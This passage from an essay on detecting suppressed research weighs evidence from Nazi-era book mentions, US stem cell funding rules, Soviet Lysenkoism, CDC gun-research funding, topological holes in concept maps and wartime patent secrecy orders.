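In their supplement, Michel and colleagues give a more exact formula. They assign the earlier average to 1929 and the later one to 1960, draw a straight line between them, and take the value for 1939 as the expected frequency. A name that appeared 10 times per billion words in the earlier period and 41 times in the later one would have an expected frequency of 20. If it actually appeared 3 times per billion words under the Nazis, its index would be 0.15. A plain average of the two periods would give an expected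 frequency of 25.5 and an index of 0.12.

The sample includes the 500 most famous people born in each year from 1800 to 1913, according to Wikipedia, except those whose names appeared fewer than 5 times per billion words in German books between 1925 and 1933. This floor removes the noisiest cases, but it also excludes everyone who was still unknown when the Nazis took power, so the index cannot detect a career that the regime prevented from starting.

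In English, fewer than 1% of people had an index below 1/5 or above 5, but in German, 9.8% were below 1/5 and 1.5% were above 5. Pablo Picasso had an index of 0.12 and the architect Walter Gropius 0.16. Hermann Maas, a Protestant minister who helped many Jews flee, had one below 0.01.

The English figures give a rough idea of how many German names would have scored this low without censorship. Even if all the extreme English cases were at the low end, they would make up less than 1% of names, or about a tenth of the 9.8% in German. If they were split evenly between the two ends, the low end would be only about a twentieth of the German figure. By this estimate, at least nine in ten of the flagged names need a specifically German explanation.

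That is probably too optimistic, because the English collection has nearly ten times as many words, so the frequencies of rare names are steadier in it. If the German text of the twentieth century were spread evenly over the years, a name at the floor would appear only about 15 times in the Nazi period, and a single biography could supply all of them. The English background also doesn't reflect changes in German taste that would have happened without censorship.

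An expert check gives a less flattering estimate. Michel and colleagues took the 50 people with the lowest scores and the 50 with the highest, and hired a guide at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, who had advanced degrees in German and Jewish literature. The guide saw the 100 names in alphabetical order, without the scores, and sorted them by how the regime would have affected each person:

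| Expert's judgement | Among the 50 lowest scores | Among the 50 highest scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Benefited | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Not obviously affected | 19 | 18 | 37 |

The reported 81% agreement on suppressed people means that 29 of the 36 people the expert called suppressed had low scores. But someone using the index to find victims would want to know how many of the low-scoring people were suppressed, and the expert confirmed only 29 of 50, or 58%. The true share could be higher, since some of the 19 people the expert didn't think were obviously affected may have been obscure victims. The check also covered only people with the highest and lowest scores, so we can't tell from it how many victims had middling scores.

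An index threshold of 1/5 probably misses many suppressed people. Michel and colleagues separately tracked people who were on Nazi blacklists of artists and writers. Mentions of blacklisted philosophers fell by 76%, political writers by 60%, artists by 56%, literary writers by 27% and historians by only 9%. An index below 1/5 requires a fall of more than 80%, so even a typical philosopher on the list would have narrowly missed the threshold, and a typical historian would have looked almost normal. Perhaps other scholars kept citing the historians, or Nazi authors named them to attack them. The historians' and philosophers' lists were also short, with 53 and 35 names. Blacklists are also imperfect records of who was suppressed. One from 1938 includes Adolf Hitler because the Nazis had banned a French edition of *Mein Kampf* with commentary.

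The index also needs data from after the restriction ended, so nobody could have calculated it before the mid-1960s, two decades after the Nazis fell. Someone studying a restriction still in force therefore has to rely on data from before it began and on a comparison group. For Chagall, for example, the contrast between English and German would have been visible by about 1940.

The later period can also bias the index. If the Nazis damaged a writer's reputation permanently, the name would still be rare in 1955–1965, so the expected frequency would be too low and the index would understate the suppression. The index could overstate the suppression of someone like Maas, whom Yad Vashem later honoured for helping Jews, because fame earned by opposing the regime raises the expected frequency for years when few people knew of that opposition.

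The comparison group can be as small as one person. The screenwriter Albert Maltz and the director Elia Kazan followed similar paths to fame until a committee of the US Congress called them to testify about communism. Maltz refused, the film studios blacklisted him, and mentions of his name declined. Kazan eventually named other people, and mentions of his name kept rising. A single pair proves little, because Kazan might have had the better career even if Maltz had not been blacklisted.

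### American stem cell research after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Making a new line of these cells meant destroying an embryo, and since 1995 US law had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, still announced in August 2000 that it would fund work on existing lines. Scientists sent in proposals, but the incoming Bush administration put them on hold. In August 2001 it allowed federal grants for work on lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones.

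This was a restriction mainly compared with what scientists had hoped for. The government had never made grants for this research, and funding it with private or state money remained legal. But many of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells, and a laboratory that used private money for new lines had to keep that work physically separate from any federally funded work.

Furman and colleagues measured the effect on follow-on work, meaning later papers that build on earlier ones, by counting citations. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted how often American and foreign authors cited them each year. They compared these with 51 core papers on RNA interference, a process by which cells switch off genes. Like stem cell research, RNA interference research took off in 1998 with a breakthrough by American scientists and attracted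 excitement, but it faced no new restriction. The calculation resembles the invented example above, comparing the United States with other countries and stem cells with RNA interference.

American follow-on work from 2002 to 2007 was on average 41% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance, a recovery that the average alone does not show.

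Output at the top 25 American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001, with no further effect after that. Both patterns make sense if the obstacle was the restriction on federal money, because rich universities could replace that money and foreign partners could work on other cell lines. The patterns are stronger evidence that the funding rule was the cause than the overall drop is, since a general loss of interest should have affected Harvard too. Researchers could study the US government's 2025 list of flagged words in the same way, by comparing people who depend on federal grants with people who don't.

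However, the timing fits poorly with the policy as the cause. American follow-on work was already 51% below expectation in 2001, although the policy came in August and Furman and colleagues estimate that papers take six months to a year from the start of a project to publication. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had discouraged scientists, and they accept that it may have mattered more than the policy. Even that explanation leaves little time for an effect on papers published in 2001, because the election was settled only in December 2000.

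The result also depends on the comparison group. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with papers from the same journal issues as the core stem cell papers, and found a similar decline and recovery. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, most of the effect disappeared, and the American decline was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They had not chosen this group as their main comparison because scientists could easily switch to such research from work on human embryonic cells.

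But if Americans had switched to adult and animal stem cells, American work there would have grown, and human embryonic work would have looked even weaker by comparison. A smaller gap suggests that something was holding back American research on all stem cells. It might have been a spillover from the controversy, in which case the comparison hides part of the policy's effect, or an unrelated American weakness, in which case the main estimate is too high.

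### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

Soviet genetics was strong before the state suppressed it. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that more than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in 1929, and that researchers moved freely between the Soviet Union, Germany and the United States. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist, promised Stalin quick improvements in crops. In August 1948, at a meeting Stalin had approved, Lysenko's view became official doctrine. That autumn the authorities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, and destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Genetics returned to teaching and research only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, lost power in 1964.

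Other countries are an obvious comparison group. Geneticists from around the world met in Stockholm in July 1948, and five years later James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Genetics was therefore advancing rapidly elsewhere when it collapsed in the Soviet Union, so the field was not intractable. Nor was there a long-standing lack of interest, since Soviet geneticists were already working in the 1920s.

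One could also compare genetics with other Soviet subjects. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) concludes that the repressive system damaged biology but caused no general decline in Soviet science.

*Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) describes a similar contrast between economic research, which collapsed, and mathematics, which thrived even though Soviet mathematicians were isolated from foreign colleagues after the 1930s. All these subjects went through the same war and the same shortages, so neither explains why genetics and economics did so much worse.

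The analyst has to choose the comparison subject carefully. In 1950 the authorities held further meetings to condemn leading work in physiology, cytology and microbiology, so comparing genetics with those fields would understate the damage to genetics. Physics escaped a similar meeting only because of its military value, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. Ptushenko describes how mathematicians, physicists and chemists helped to revive genetics, and in 1956 and 1957 physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences took in some of the banned research by opening genetics laboratories. More than 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955, including Zeldovich and Khariton, who had worked on chain reactions before the war.

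A count of papers would face two further problems. First, a baseline taken from the years just before 1948 would reflect a field that was already badly damaged. Stalin's police had arrested and shot geneticists from 1936 onwards, and Nikolai Vavilov, the field's leader, died in prison in 1943. Second, papers would be hard to classify by their institute or stated doctrine. Lysenko ran the Academy's Institute of Genetics, so its papers might reject genetics altogether, and some plant breeders kept using genetic methods but credited their results to Lysenko's doctrine.

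The end date is also uncertain. In *Lysenko unemployed*, Gordin dates the ban from 1948 to 1965 but argues against a simple story of rise and fall. A genetics textbook had already appeared in 1963, and Lysenko's supporters went on running agricultural schools long after he lost power.

The countries allied with the Soviet Union offer a better test, because they dropped Lysenko's doctrine at different times. East Germany hardly adopted it. In Hungary criticism of the doctrine began in 1953, in Poland articles supporting it disappeared after 1956, and in Romania it survived until the mid-1960s. If the doctrine held genetics back, publishing in the field should have recovered first in Hungary, then in Poland and last in Romania. A worldwide event such as the discovery of DNA's structure would not produce that order, although a general political thaw in each country might.

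### American gun research and the number of deaths

When there are no good figures from before a restriction, analysts sometimes compare a topic with other subjects of similar importance. The best-known example is gun violence. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control", as CBS News' *Gun violence research a low priority for federal funding* reports. The rule did not forbid research on guns, but Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had been spending on that research.

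In 2017 David Stark and Nigam Shah calculated how much research each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014 would receive based on its death rate. They fitted one line relating death rates to federal funding and another relating them to publications, using logarithms because the causes differ widely in size. According to MPR News (2017), the lines predicted $1.4 billion in funding and 38,897 papers for gun violence. The actual figures were $22 million and 1,738 papers, or 1.6% and 4.5% of the predictions.

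Those are enormous shortfalls, and the 1996 rule may well have contributed to them. But they cannot by themselves show suppression. ScienceBlog's *Gun violence research underfunded, understudied compared to other leading causes of death* reports that falls received even less money relative to their death toll than guns did, and no law discouraged research on falls. Perhaps funders neglect injuries in general because they prefer disease research. Also, some cause of death has to come last in any list of 30.

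The Trace (2017) explains that the prediction assumes research ought to follow deaths. Funders also consider how much suffering a problem causes, whether scientists have promising ideas and how well patients organise. Deaths are also only one measure of need, and counting lost years of life instead would probably make the shortfall for gun violence larger, because its victims are often young. Falls would look less neglected, because they mostly kill old people.

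Another weakness of the publication figures is that they come from MEDLINE, an index of medical journals. Almost all research on hypertension appears in medical journals, but criminologists and economists also study gun violence and often publish elsewhere. Part of the apparent shortage of gun violence research may therefore be due to MEDLINE's coverage.

The gun-control advocacy group Everytown for Gun Safety repeated the funding comparison for 2008 to 2017 and found that guns ranked 13th in deaths but 29th in funding. This shows that the shortfall lasted but adds little evidence about its cause, because the group used much the same method and again had no data from before 1996.

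A more informative difference-in-differences study could compare CDC spending on research into guns with its spending on research into falls and drowning, before and after 1996, and check whether privately funded gun research followed the same path. Congress resumed dedicated funding for gun research in the 2020 budget, which gives a second date to test. If gun research fell behind research on other injuries after 1996 and caught up after 2020, the restriction would be a much better explanation than a general neglect of injuries. Even then, more shootings or greater public concern could account for some of the later growth.

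### Work that moves, and restraint that reaches everyone

Comparison groups can mislead when a restriction pushes research into them. In the invented example, other countries published 15 more papers a year after the ban. Suppose that all 15 came from scientists who had left the country with the ban, and that output elsewhere would otherwise have stayed at 60. The ban would then have reduced the country's output by 30 papers a year and the world's by only 15. But the proportional calculation would treat the 25% growth elsewhere as unrelated to the ban and apply the same rate to the country, giving an expected output of 100 papers and an estimated loss of 50.

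Following individual authors helps to detect work that has moved abroad. If the new foreign papers come from people who used to publish in the restricted country, the analyst should count them as displaced work, not as part of the normal trend. Joint papers are harder to assign to a country. Furman and colleagues assigned each paper to its corresponding author's country, then checked that counting every paper with at least one American address gave similar results.

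Sometimes work on a restricted subject is written at home but published abroad. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the Lysenko affair that could not appear in the Soviet Union. According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, it circulated there in illegal copies and came out abroad in English translation, after which the authorities put Medvedev in a psychiatric hospital and later expelled him. Someone who compared Soviet books with English ones would correctly find that the subject was missing from the Soviet books, but might wrongly conclude that only foreigners were writing about it.

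A restriction that applies everywhere leaves no unrestricted country to compare with. The Asilomar moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was meant for biologists in all countries, and the 1971 treaty on psychedelic drugs covered most of the places where psychiatrists might have studied them. By early 1942 physicists in Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union had all stopped publishing on fission, for different reasons. In such cases an analyst comparing countries would find no difference and might conclude that interest had faded naturally.

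When a restriction applies in every country, a topic can still be compared with other subjects. If biologists everywhere stop one kind of experiment but continue similar ones, a worldwide decline in biology cannot be the reason. But they may have stopped because the experiments were difficult or no longer produced results, and comparing countries cannot help rule that out.

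## Empty spaces surrounded by dense literature

Comparing countries or subjects depends on counting papers. Some gaps have never contained any, but an analyst can still study the work around them. If many papers link neighbouring concepts and none combines them all, the space between them may be a topic that people have avoided. Researchers look for such spaces by mapping the literature and using a branch of mathematics to detect holes in the map. However, ordinary research also leaves an enormous number of holes.

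### Undiscovered public knowledge

The information scientist Don Swanson showed in 1986 that an empty space between two literatures can be worth filling. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* retraces his reasoning. People with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together. Other papers reported that an acid in fish oil reduces both viscosity and clumping. Swanson combined the two findings and proposed that fish oil might help these patients. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for published findings scattered among researchers who are unaware of one another.

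The connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease was neglected, not suppressed, even though there was published work on each. It was also hard to pick out from other missing connections. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) ranked possible new links between two topics by how many related topics the two shared. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's disease, and magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came 166th for migraine.

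*EpiphaNet* distinguishes closed searches, which look for connections between two given topics, from open searches, which start with one topic and look for others that might be connected to it. An analyst looking for suppressed topics usually has no pair in mind, so the search has to be open and will return a long list.

### Turning papers into a map

The simplest map is a co-occurrence network. Each concept is a point, and a link joins two concepts once a paper has used both. Each link has a date, so the network grows over time. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such networks from 34 million papers, using subject labels from the Microsoft Academic Graph index. In *Co-occurrence simplicial complexes in mathematics*, Salnikov, Cassese and colleagues (2018) searched the full text of papers for theorems, lemmas and equations from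 a Wikipedia list.

An embedding instead gives every concept a position in a space with many dimensions. *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, by Jiajie Luo and James Evans, uses the program Word2Vec to place concepts in 100 dimensions. Concepts end up close together if papers often use them together or use them with the same other concepts. *What is missing from this picture?*, by Yadav, Smith and colleagues (2025), embeds whole documents, in this case 114,822 publications from the University of Florida. They point out that a map made from papers of a limited period lacks older and newer work, so some of its holes may only reflect the dates chosen.

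A hole on a map is therefore only a candidate for a gap, because there may be no reason to expect papers there.

### A ring of four concepts

Suppose papers link sleep with caffeine, caffeine with chess, chess with memory, and memory with sleep, but no paper links sleep with chess or caffeine with memory. The four concepts form a ring around a hole. If the last of the four links appeared in 2008, the hole was "born" that year.

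In 2013 someone publishes a paper linking sleep and chess. Kedrick and colleagues treat any three concepts as a filled triangle once each pair is linked, so the new link divides the ring into two filled triangles and the hole "dies" after five years. Salnikov and colleagues fill a triangle only when a single paper uses all three concepts. By their rule, the 2013 paper would split the hole into two empty triangles.

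In an embedding, birth and death are distances rather than dates. The analyst draws a ball around each concept, gradually increases the radius of all the balls, and links two concepts when their balls touch. Suppose that neighbours on the ring are 1 unit apart, sleep and chess are 1.3 units apart, and caffeine and memory are about 1.5 units apart:

| Radius of the balls | State of the map |
|---|---|
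| Below 0.50 | Four separate concepts |
| 0.50 | Neighbours link up and the hole is born |
| 0.65 | Sleep and chess link up, two triangles fill the ring and the hole dies |

Luo and Evans use the radius at death, here 0.65, as the size of the hole. Its persistence is the difference between the radii at death and birth, here 0.15. A hole with low persistence may be an accident of where the points fell.

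Every loop in an embedding eventually dies as the balls grow, whether or not anyone has published on it. To decide whether researchers have filled it, Luo and Evans check whether a paper from the same year uses all three concepts in the triangle that completes the filling. In this example two triangles appear at the same radius, so a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses one, perhaps sleep, chess and memory. A paper on sleep, caffeine and chess would then not count. Apparently, a hole can also count as unfilled if the only papers on the combination are from earlier years.

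A *k*-simplex is a set of *k* + 1 joined concepts, so it is a point when *k* = 0, an edge when *k* = 1, a triangle when *k* = 2 and a tetrahedron when *k* = 3. Luo and Evans use a Vietoris–Rips complex, in which a set of concepts forms a simplex at radius *r* if no two of them are more than 2*r* apart. The boundary map ∂ₖ replaces each *k*-simplex with its faces, so a triangle becomes its three edges and an edge becomes its two endpoints. In the simplest form of the calculation, a face that appears twice cancels out.

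A cycle is a collection of simplices whose boundary is zero. The ring is a cycle because each concept is an endpoint of two edges, so all the endpoints cancel. Once the two triangles are present, the ring is also a boundary, because adding the triangles' edges cancels the shared edge between sleep and chess and leaves the ring. A hole is a cycle that is not a boundary. In symbols, Hₖ = ker ∂ₖ / im ∂ₖ₊₁, where ker ∂ₖ contains the cycles and im ∂ₖ₊₁ contains the boundaries. The dimension of Hₖ is the number of independent holes of order *k*. For the ring, the dimension of H₁ is 1 from radius 0.50 until 0.65, and 0 after that. Persistent homology tracks these holes across all radii and pairs each hole's birth with its death.

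### Holes in 19 disciplines

Luo and Evans mapped 19 disciplines for every year from 2005 to 2019, using concept labels from OpenAlex, an open index of more than 250 million works. They looked for holes of three orders. An order-0 hole is a break between two concepts or clusters, and a paper fills it by combining two concepts. An order-1 hole is a loop, which a paper fills by combining three concepts. An order-2 hole is a cavity, like the inside of a hollow ball, and filling it takes a combination of four.

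The last two columns below apply the trends that they fitted across disciplines to an imaginary discipline with 5,000 concepts:

| Order | Share filled | Holes, 5,000 concepts | Filled, 5,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (break) | 73.5% | about 5,000 | about 3,500 |
| 1 (loop) | 8.1% | about 9,400 | about 700 |
| 2 (cavity) | 0.2% | about 34,000 | about 50 |

The order-2 results are less complete because the calculation was too demanding for six large disciplines (biology, chemistry, computer science, engineering, medicine and physics). Their totals are extrapolated from the other 13.

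Researchers filled larger holes less often when the holes were loops or cavities, and they filled almost none of the largest. The share of breaks they filled stayed mostly between 65% and 80% at all sizes. Among loops still open, papers closed about 6.2% of the smallest tenth each year and 0.4% of the largest tenth.

This pattern has ordinary explanations. Few scientists know three or four distant subjects, and few reviewers can judge work that combines them. Some combinations may also be useful only when every part is present. Luo and Evans cite drug combinations whose effects cannot be predicted from tests of pairs. Researchers who try two drugs at a time would see no sign that they were getting closer to a useful one. People also tend to stay near familiar subjects, as biologists do when they keep returning to the same few genes.

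A simulation supports the last explanation. Luo and Evans generated artificial papers with as many concepts as real ones and checked which holes they filled. Papers with randomly chosen concepts filled almost no loops or cavities. Papers that combined concepts close together on the map filled about as many holes as real papers did, as long as the preference for nearby concepts was neither too weak nor too strong. Like the real papers, the artificial ones left most loops and cavities empty, even though the simulation involved no censorship.

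The study also followed the concepts around each hole for five years. Where a paper had filled a break, the two concepts moved apart at about a fifth of the rate for comparable unfilled breaks. For loops, the figure was about two fifths. The main text describes the effect as growing stronger with order, but the supplementary results show no difference for cavities. The concepts around filled holes were already steadier before the filling, so the filling cannot account for the whole difference. Perhaps researchers tend to fill holes in settled areas, where the next step is easier to see.

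These movements are of little use for diagnosing a particular hole, because the average distance between a hole's concepts typically changes by about 0.03 from one year to the next, while filling a hole changes that distance by about 0.005 on average.

### How holes open and close over time

The co-occurrence studies can show when a hole formed, which a single embedding cannot. Kedrick and colleagues found that 0.84% of papers open a hole by completing a ring of concepts, twice the share they got after shuffling the concept labels among papers. Real research therefore produces rings with empty centres more often than chance would.

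In a 1994 paper, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small case of the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Earlier papers had linked computational work on DNA to this problem only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman's direct link completed a ring of topics around a hole in the literature. A little over two years later, Mitsunori Ogihara and Animesh Ray closed the hole by simulating Boolean circuits with DNA.

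Many holes take a long time to close. Kedrick and colleagues found that larger holes stay open longer and that holes close faster in fast-moving fields such as medicine. An analyst should therefore compare a hole's age with that of similar holes in the same field. Slow recognition may also keep holes open. Papers that open holes receive about 6% fewer citations than ordinary papers in their first five years but 31% more over twenty years. An analyst who checks only the first five years might mistake slow recognition for avoidance.

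Salnikov and colleagues collected 54,177 mathematics papers posted online between January 1994 and March 2007, in which they found 1,067 of the concepts on their list. Most holes were still open at the end of this period, and those ringed by more concepts lasted longer on average. Some holes had formed late and had little time to close, so the study cannot show how many would have stayed open for decades.

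Mathematics is a useful check because there is rarely a reason to suppress research there, except for some work in cryptography. If holes are common and long-lasting in mathematics, suppression probably isn't needed to explain them in other fields. *Architecture and evolution of semantic networks in mathematics texts* (2019) looks for holes within single texts, where a hole can appear because the author has not yet explained how the concepts fit together.

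However, Salnikov and colleagues did not compare their holes with those in randomised data, because the calculation was too demanding. The comparison matters because any sparse network contains some rings. *The network structure of scientific revolutions* (2020), which studies concepts on Wikipedia, makes such a comparison, using networks whose links have been redirected at random.

### Why emptiness is weak evidence

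The fill rates give a rough estimate of how much an unfilled hole should raise suspicion of suppression. Suppose every suppressed combination leaves an unfilled hole, and all other holes go unfilled at the rates Luo and Evans found. Only 26.5% of breaks normally go unfilled, so an unfilled break would be about 3.8 times as likely if the combination had been suppressed as if it had not. The ratio is 1.09 for a loop and 1.002 for a cavity, so an empty cavity is almost no evidence of suppression.

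Even a large suppression campaign would be hard to find this way. The imaginary discipline with 5,000 concepts has about 34,000 unfilled cavities. If someone had suppressed a hundred of them, an analyst picking a cavity at random would have about a 1 in 340 chance of finding a suppressed one.

Filling a hole in the literature seems to bring few extra citations in itself, so an open hole is not an obvious missed opportunity that needs a special explanation. Papers that fill loops are 1.76 times as likely as papers in general to be among the 1% most cited, but they also tend to carry more concept labels. When Luo and Evans compared them with papers carrying the same number of labels, the ratio fell to 1.09. The extra citations seem to go mainly to papers that cover many subjects.

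### Features that might strengthen the case

An analyst would need another feature that is common around suppressed topics and rare around other holes. The suggestions below are untested, since none of the hole studies applied them to topics known to have been suppressed.

A hole that reopens would show that people had once been able to do the work. Kedrick and colleagues and Salnikov and colleagues never remove a link from their networks, so in their studies a closed hole stays closed. An analyst could redraw the network using only the previous five years of papers. A map of American physics for 1939 would link fission with neutron experiments, and most of those links would be gone from a map for 1941 to 1945. But this method would be another way to measure a sudden drop in publication, so the same rival explanations would apply. In embeddings, a small hole might also reopen because the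 program places the concepts slightly differently each year.

A small loop that has stayed open for a decade is not in itself suspicious, even though researchers could easily close it. If papers closed 6.2% of the smallest loops every year, 53% would still be open after ten years and 28% after twenty. The real shares would probably be higher, because some loops are harder to close than others and the easy ones go first.

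Researchers also commonly approach a hole from several sides. Kedrick and colleagues counted later papers that used at least two of the concepts around a hole. Holes with four concepts around them had 139 such papers on average, and those with six or more had about 6,100. The count might be more useful if the analyst compared holes of the same size and age in the same field. If one hole had ten times as many nearby papers as the others and was still open, lack of interest would be a poor explanation, though difficulty would still be a good one.

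Comparing maps from different countries seems more promising, because a national ban should leave a hole in one country's literature that foreign papers fill. Yadav and colleagues compare older and newer research using a measure that could also help compare countries. It is based on how much earlier a hole closes when the analyst adds a second set of points. If the hole was born at radius *b*, originally died at *d* and now dies at *d′*, the measure is (*d* − *d′*)/(*d* − *b*). Suppose the four points in the earlier example were Soviet biology papers, and adding foreign papers closed the hole at 0.56 instead of 0.65. The measure would be 0.09/0.15, or 60%.

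Adding points can only close a hole earlier or leave it unchanged, so a large foreign literature would fill some holes simply because of its size. Comparing the results with those for another subject would help correct for this. If foreign papers filled far more of the holes in Soviet genetics than in Soviet chemistry, the difference would be some evidence of suppression, but it could also mean that Soviet geneticists lacked equipment or had different interests.

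### Topics with no place on the map

A topic suppressed from the start may have no concept on the map. In 1941 the *Physical Review* was holding back letters that reported the discovery of plutonium. A map of that year's open literature would have had no point for plutonium, and its absence could have left a hole only if papers happened to link the related concepts in a ring. Even then, an analyst would have known only which concepts surrounded the missing topic.

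A map drawn today could look different, because Microsoft Academic Graph applies standard labels to papers of all periods. Kedrick and colleagues note that these labels may not match the original authors' words. Modern labels can help a historian find early work on a subject that had no name yet, but they also give the historian knowledge that readers at the time lacked.

Cut-offs can remove concepts that do exist. Luo and Evans exclude any concept that fewer than ten works use, because the program cannot place it reliably. The rule removes at most 2.3% of concepts in any discipline and year, so it probably has little effect on their overall results. But a topic that censors have nearly eliminated is especially likely to fall below the cut-off.

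Removing a concept can also create a false hole. In the invented example, suppose nine papers on attention between them also mention sleep, caffeine, chess and memory. Under the rule Kedrick and colleagues use, attention would form a filled triangle with each neighbouring pair, so the ring would have no hole. If a cut-off of ten papers removed attention, a hole would appear where those nine papers belong.

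Inconsistent names cause similar errors. Salnikov and colleagues treat different names for the same theorem as separate concepts, so a combination can look empty because the papers on it use the other name. Their Wikipedia list also lacks some concepts. Anyone who acts on a hole should check for such errors first. That includes builders of AI systems like the one in *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026), which passes gaps in a concept graph to a language model.

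The opposite error can also occur, because a paper can close a hole without researching the combination. In the mathematics study, the paper with the most concepts among those that closed a loop was a survey of differential geometry, which mentioned 38. Similarly, a review that mentioned a banned topic alongside its neighbours could make the topic look like an ordinary, active part of the field.

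## Papers and patents that nobody follows up

A citation dead-end is a paper or patent that, judging by citations, has much less follow-on work than similar ones of the same age. It differs from a hole in a concept map, where nobody has published at all. Secrecy can produce dead-ends, because people cannot build on an invention they have never heard of, but so can a fatal error, an obscure journal or an idea that came too early. The best evidence on secrecy comes from American patents, because the government kept records of the ones it hid and later released most of them.

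### Measuring follow-on work

The simplest measure is whether anyone has cited a paper or patent. What a lack of citations means depends on the corpus. About 86% of the wartime American patents discussed below had at least one citation by 1979, so an uncited one was unusual. Scientific articles often have few citations. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues, 2016) reports a median of one citation for articles in Web of Science, a large index of journals.

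Counting a paper's citations by years since publication shows when they are missing. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual pattern, in which citations peak a few years after publication and then decline. A shortfall in the early years has different likely causes from one that begins after twenty years.

An analyst can also separate self-citations, which come from the same author or company, from citations by others. Secrecy hides an invention from outsiders but not from its owner, so it should mainly reduce outside citations. Some self-citation is normal. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) cites an estimate that self-citations make up about 20% of citations in the natural and medical sciences and 10% in the social sciences and humanities.

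Finally, an analyst can track new terms, which may spread even when nobody cites the work that introduced them. Scanning errors make this harder. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found the word "radar" in the scanned text of nineteenth-century patents on washing machines and burglar alarms. Gross therefore dated new words by their first use in patent titles, which have cleaner transcriptions.

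Patent citations need extra care because the inventor often did not choose them. According to Gross, Patent Office examiners seem to have added most of them until 1992, to record which earlier inventions a new one resembled. A citation from that period is evidence that a closely related invention followed, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

### American secrecy orders in the Second World War

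In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. An order stopped the examination of the application, and from 1941 an inventor who broke it risked two years in prison. Examiners referred applications that seemed relevant to defence for review, and a recommendation from any one of four government agencies was enough for an order. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled almost all the orders still in force, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross's study excludes the atomic bomb project's patents.

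Comparing secret patents directly with others would give the wrong answer because reviewers picked out important inventions. Secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than unreviewed patents of the same class and year. The average was 4.6. Searching the least-cited patents of the 1940s would therefore have been a poor way to find secret inventions.

Gross instead compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. The last column of the table shows the difference in the likelihood of receiving any citation between secret patents and patents in the same class that reviewers had considered and left open. That column covers only companies and inventors without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency, while the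 delays are for all secret patents.

| Year of application | Extra delay before grant | Difference in probability of any citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 |

Between 1940 and 1945 the difference rose by 12.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 22). Gross and NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, both describe this as "nearly 15%". That is correct as a proportion, since 12.9 points is 15% of the 86% of patents that received any citation, but slightly too high in percentage points.

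Across all secret patents, the rise was only 3.0 points, and among the agency's contractors the figure fell by 1.6 points. Either change could easily be chance, but the difference between contractors and others probably isn't. Secrecy may have harmed contractors less because they could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. An analyst who didn't know which firms were contractors would have found no clear effect.

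A rise like this could also appear if reviewers had become choosier and picked better inventions in 1945 than in 1940. If anything, they seem to have become less choosy, since they ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945. Gross also checked self-citations, meaning citations by the patent's owner. Better selection should have raised both self-citations and citations by others, while shorter secrecy should have raised only citations by others. Gross found an effect only in citations by others. However, the average patent had only 0.27 self-citations, against 4.27 citations by others, so a modest effect on self-citations would have been hard to detect.

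The missing citations were mostly early ones. Inventors who applied for patents three or four years after a secret invention were less likely to build on it if it had stayed secret for long, but the difference faded among later patents. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the originals permanently. The effect was clearest for a patent's first one or two citations and disappeared at higher citation counts.

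The Patent Office did not require patents to list references until February 1947, so the record lacks citations made by earlier patents. Open patents from 1940 therefore lost several years of citations, while many secret ones lost fewer because they had only just been published. This gap probably makes the effect of secrecy look smaller than it was, and it means nobody can use patent citations to trace what happened during the war.

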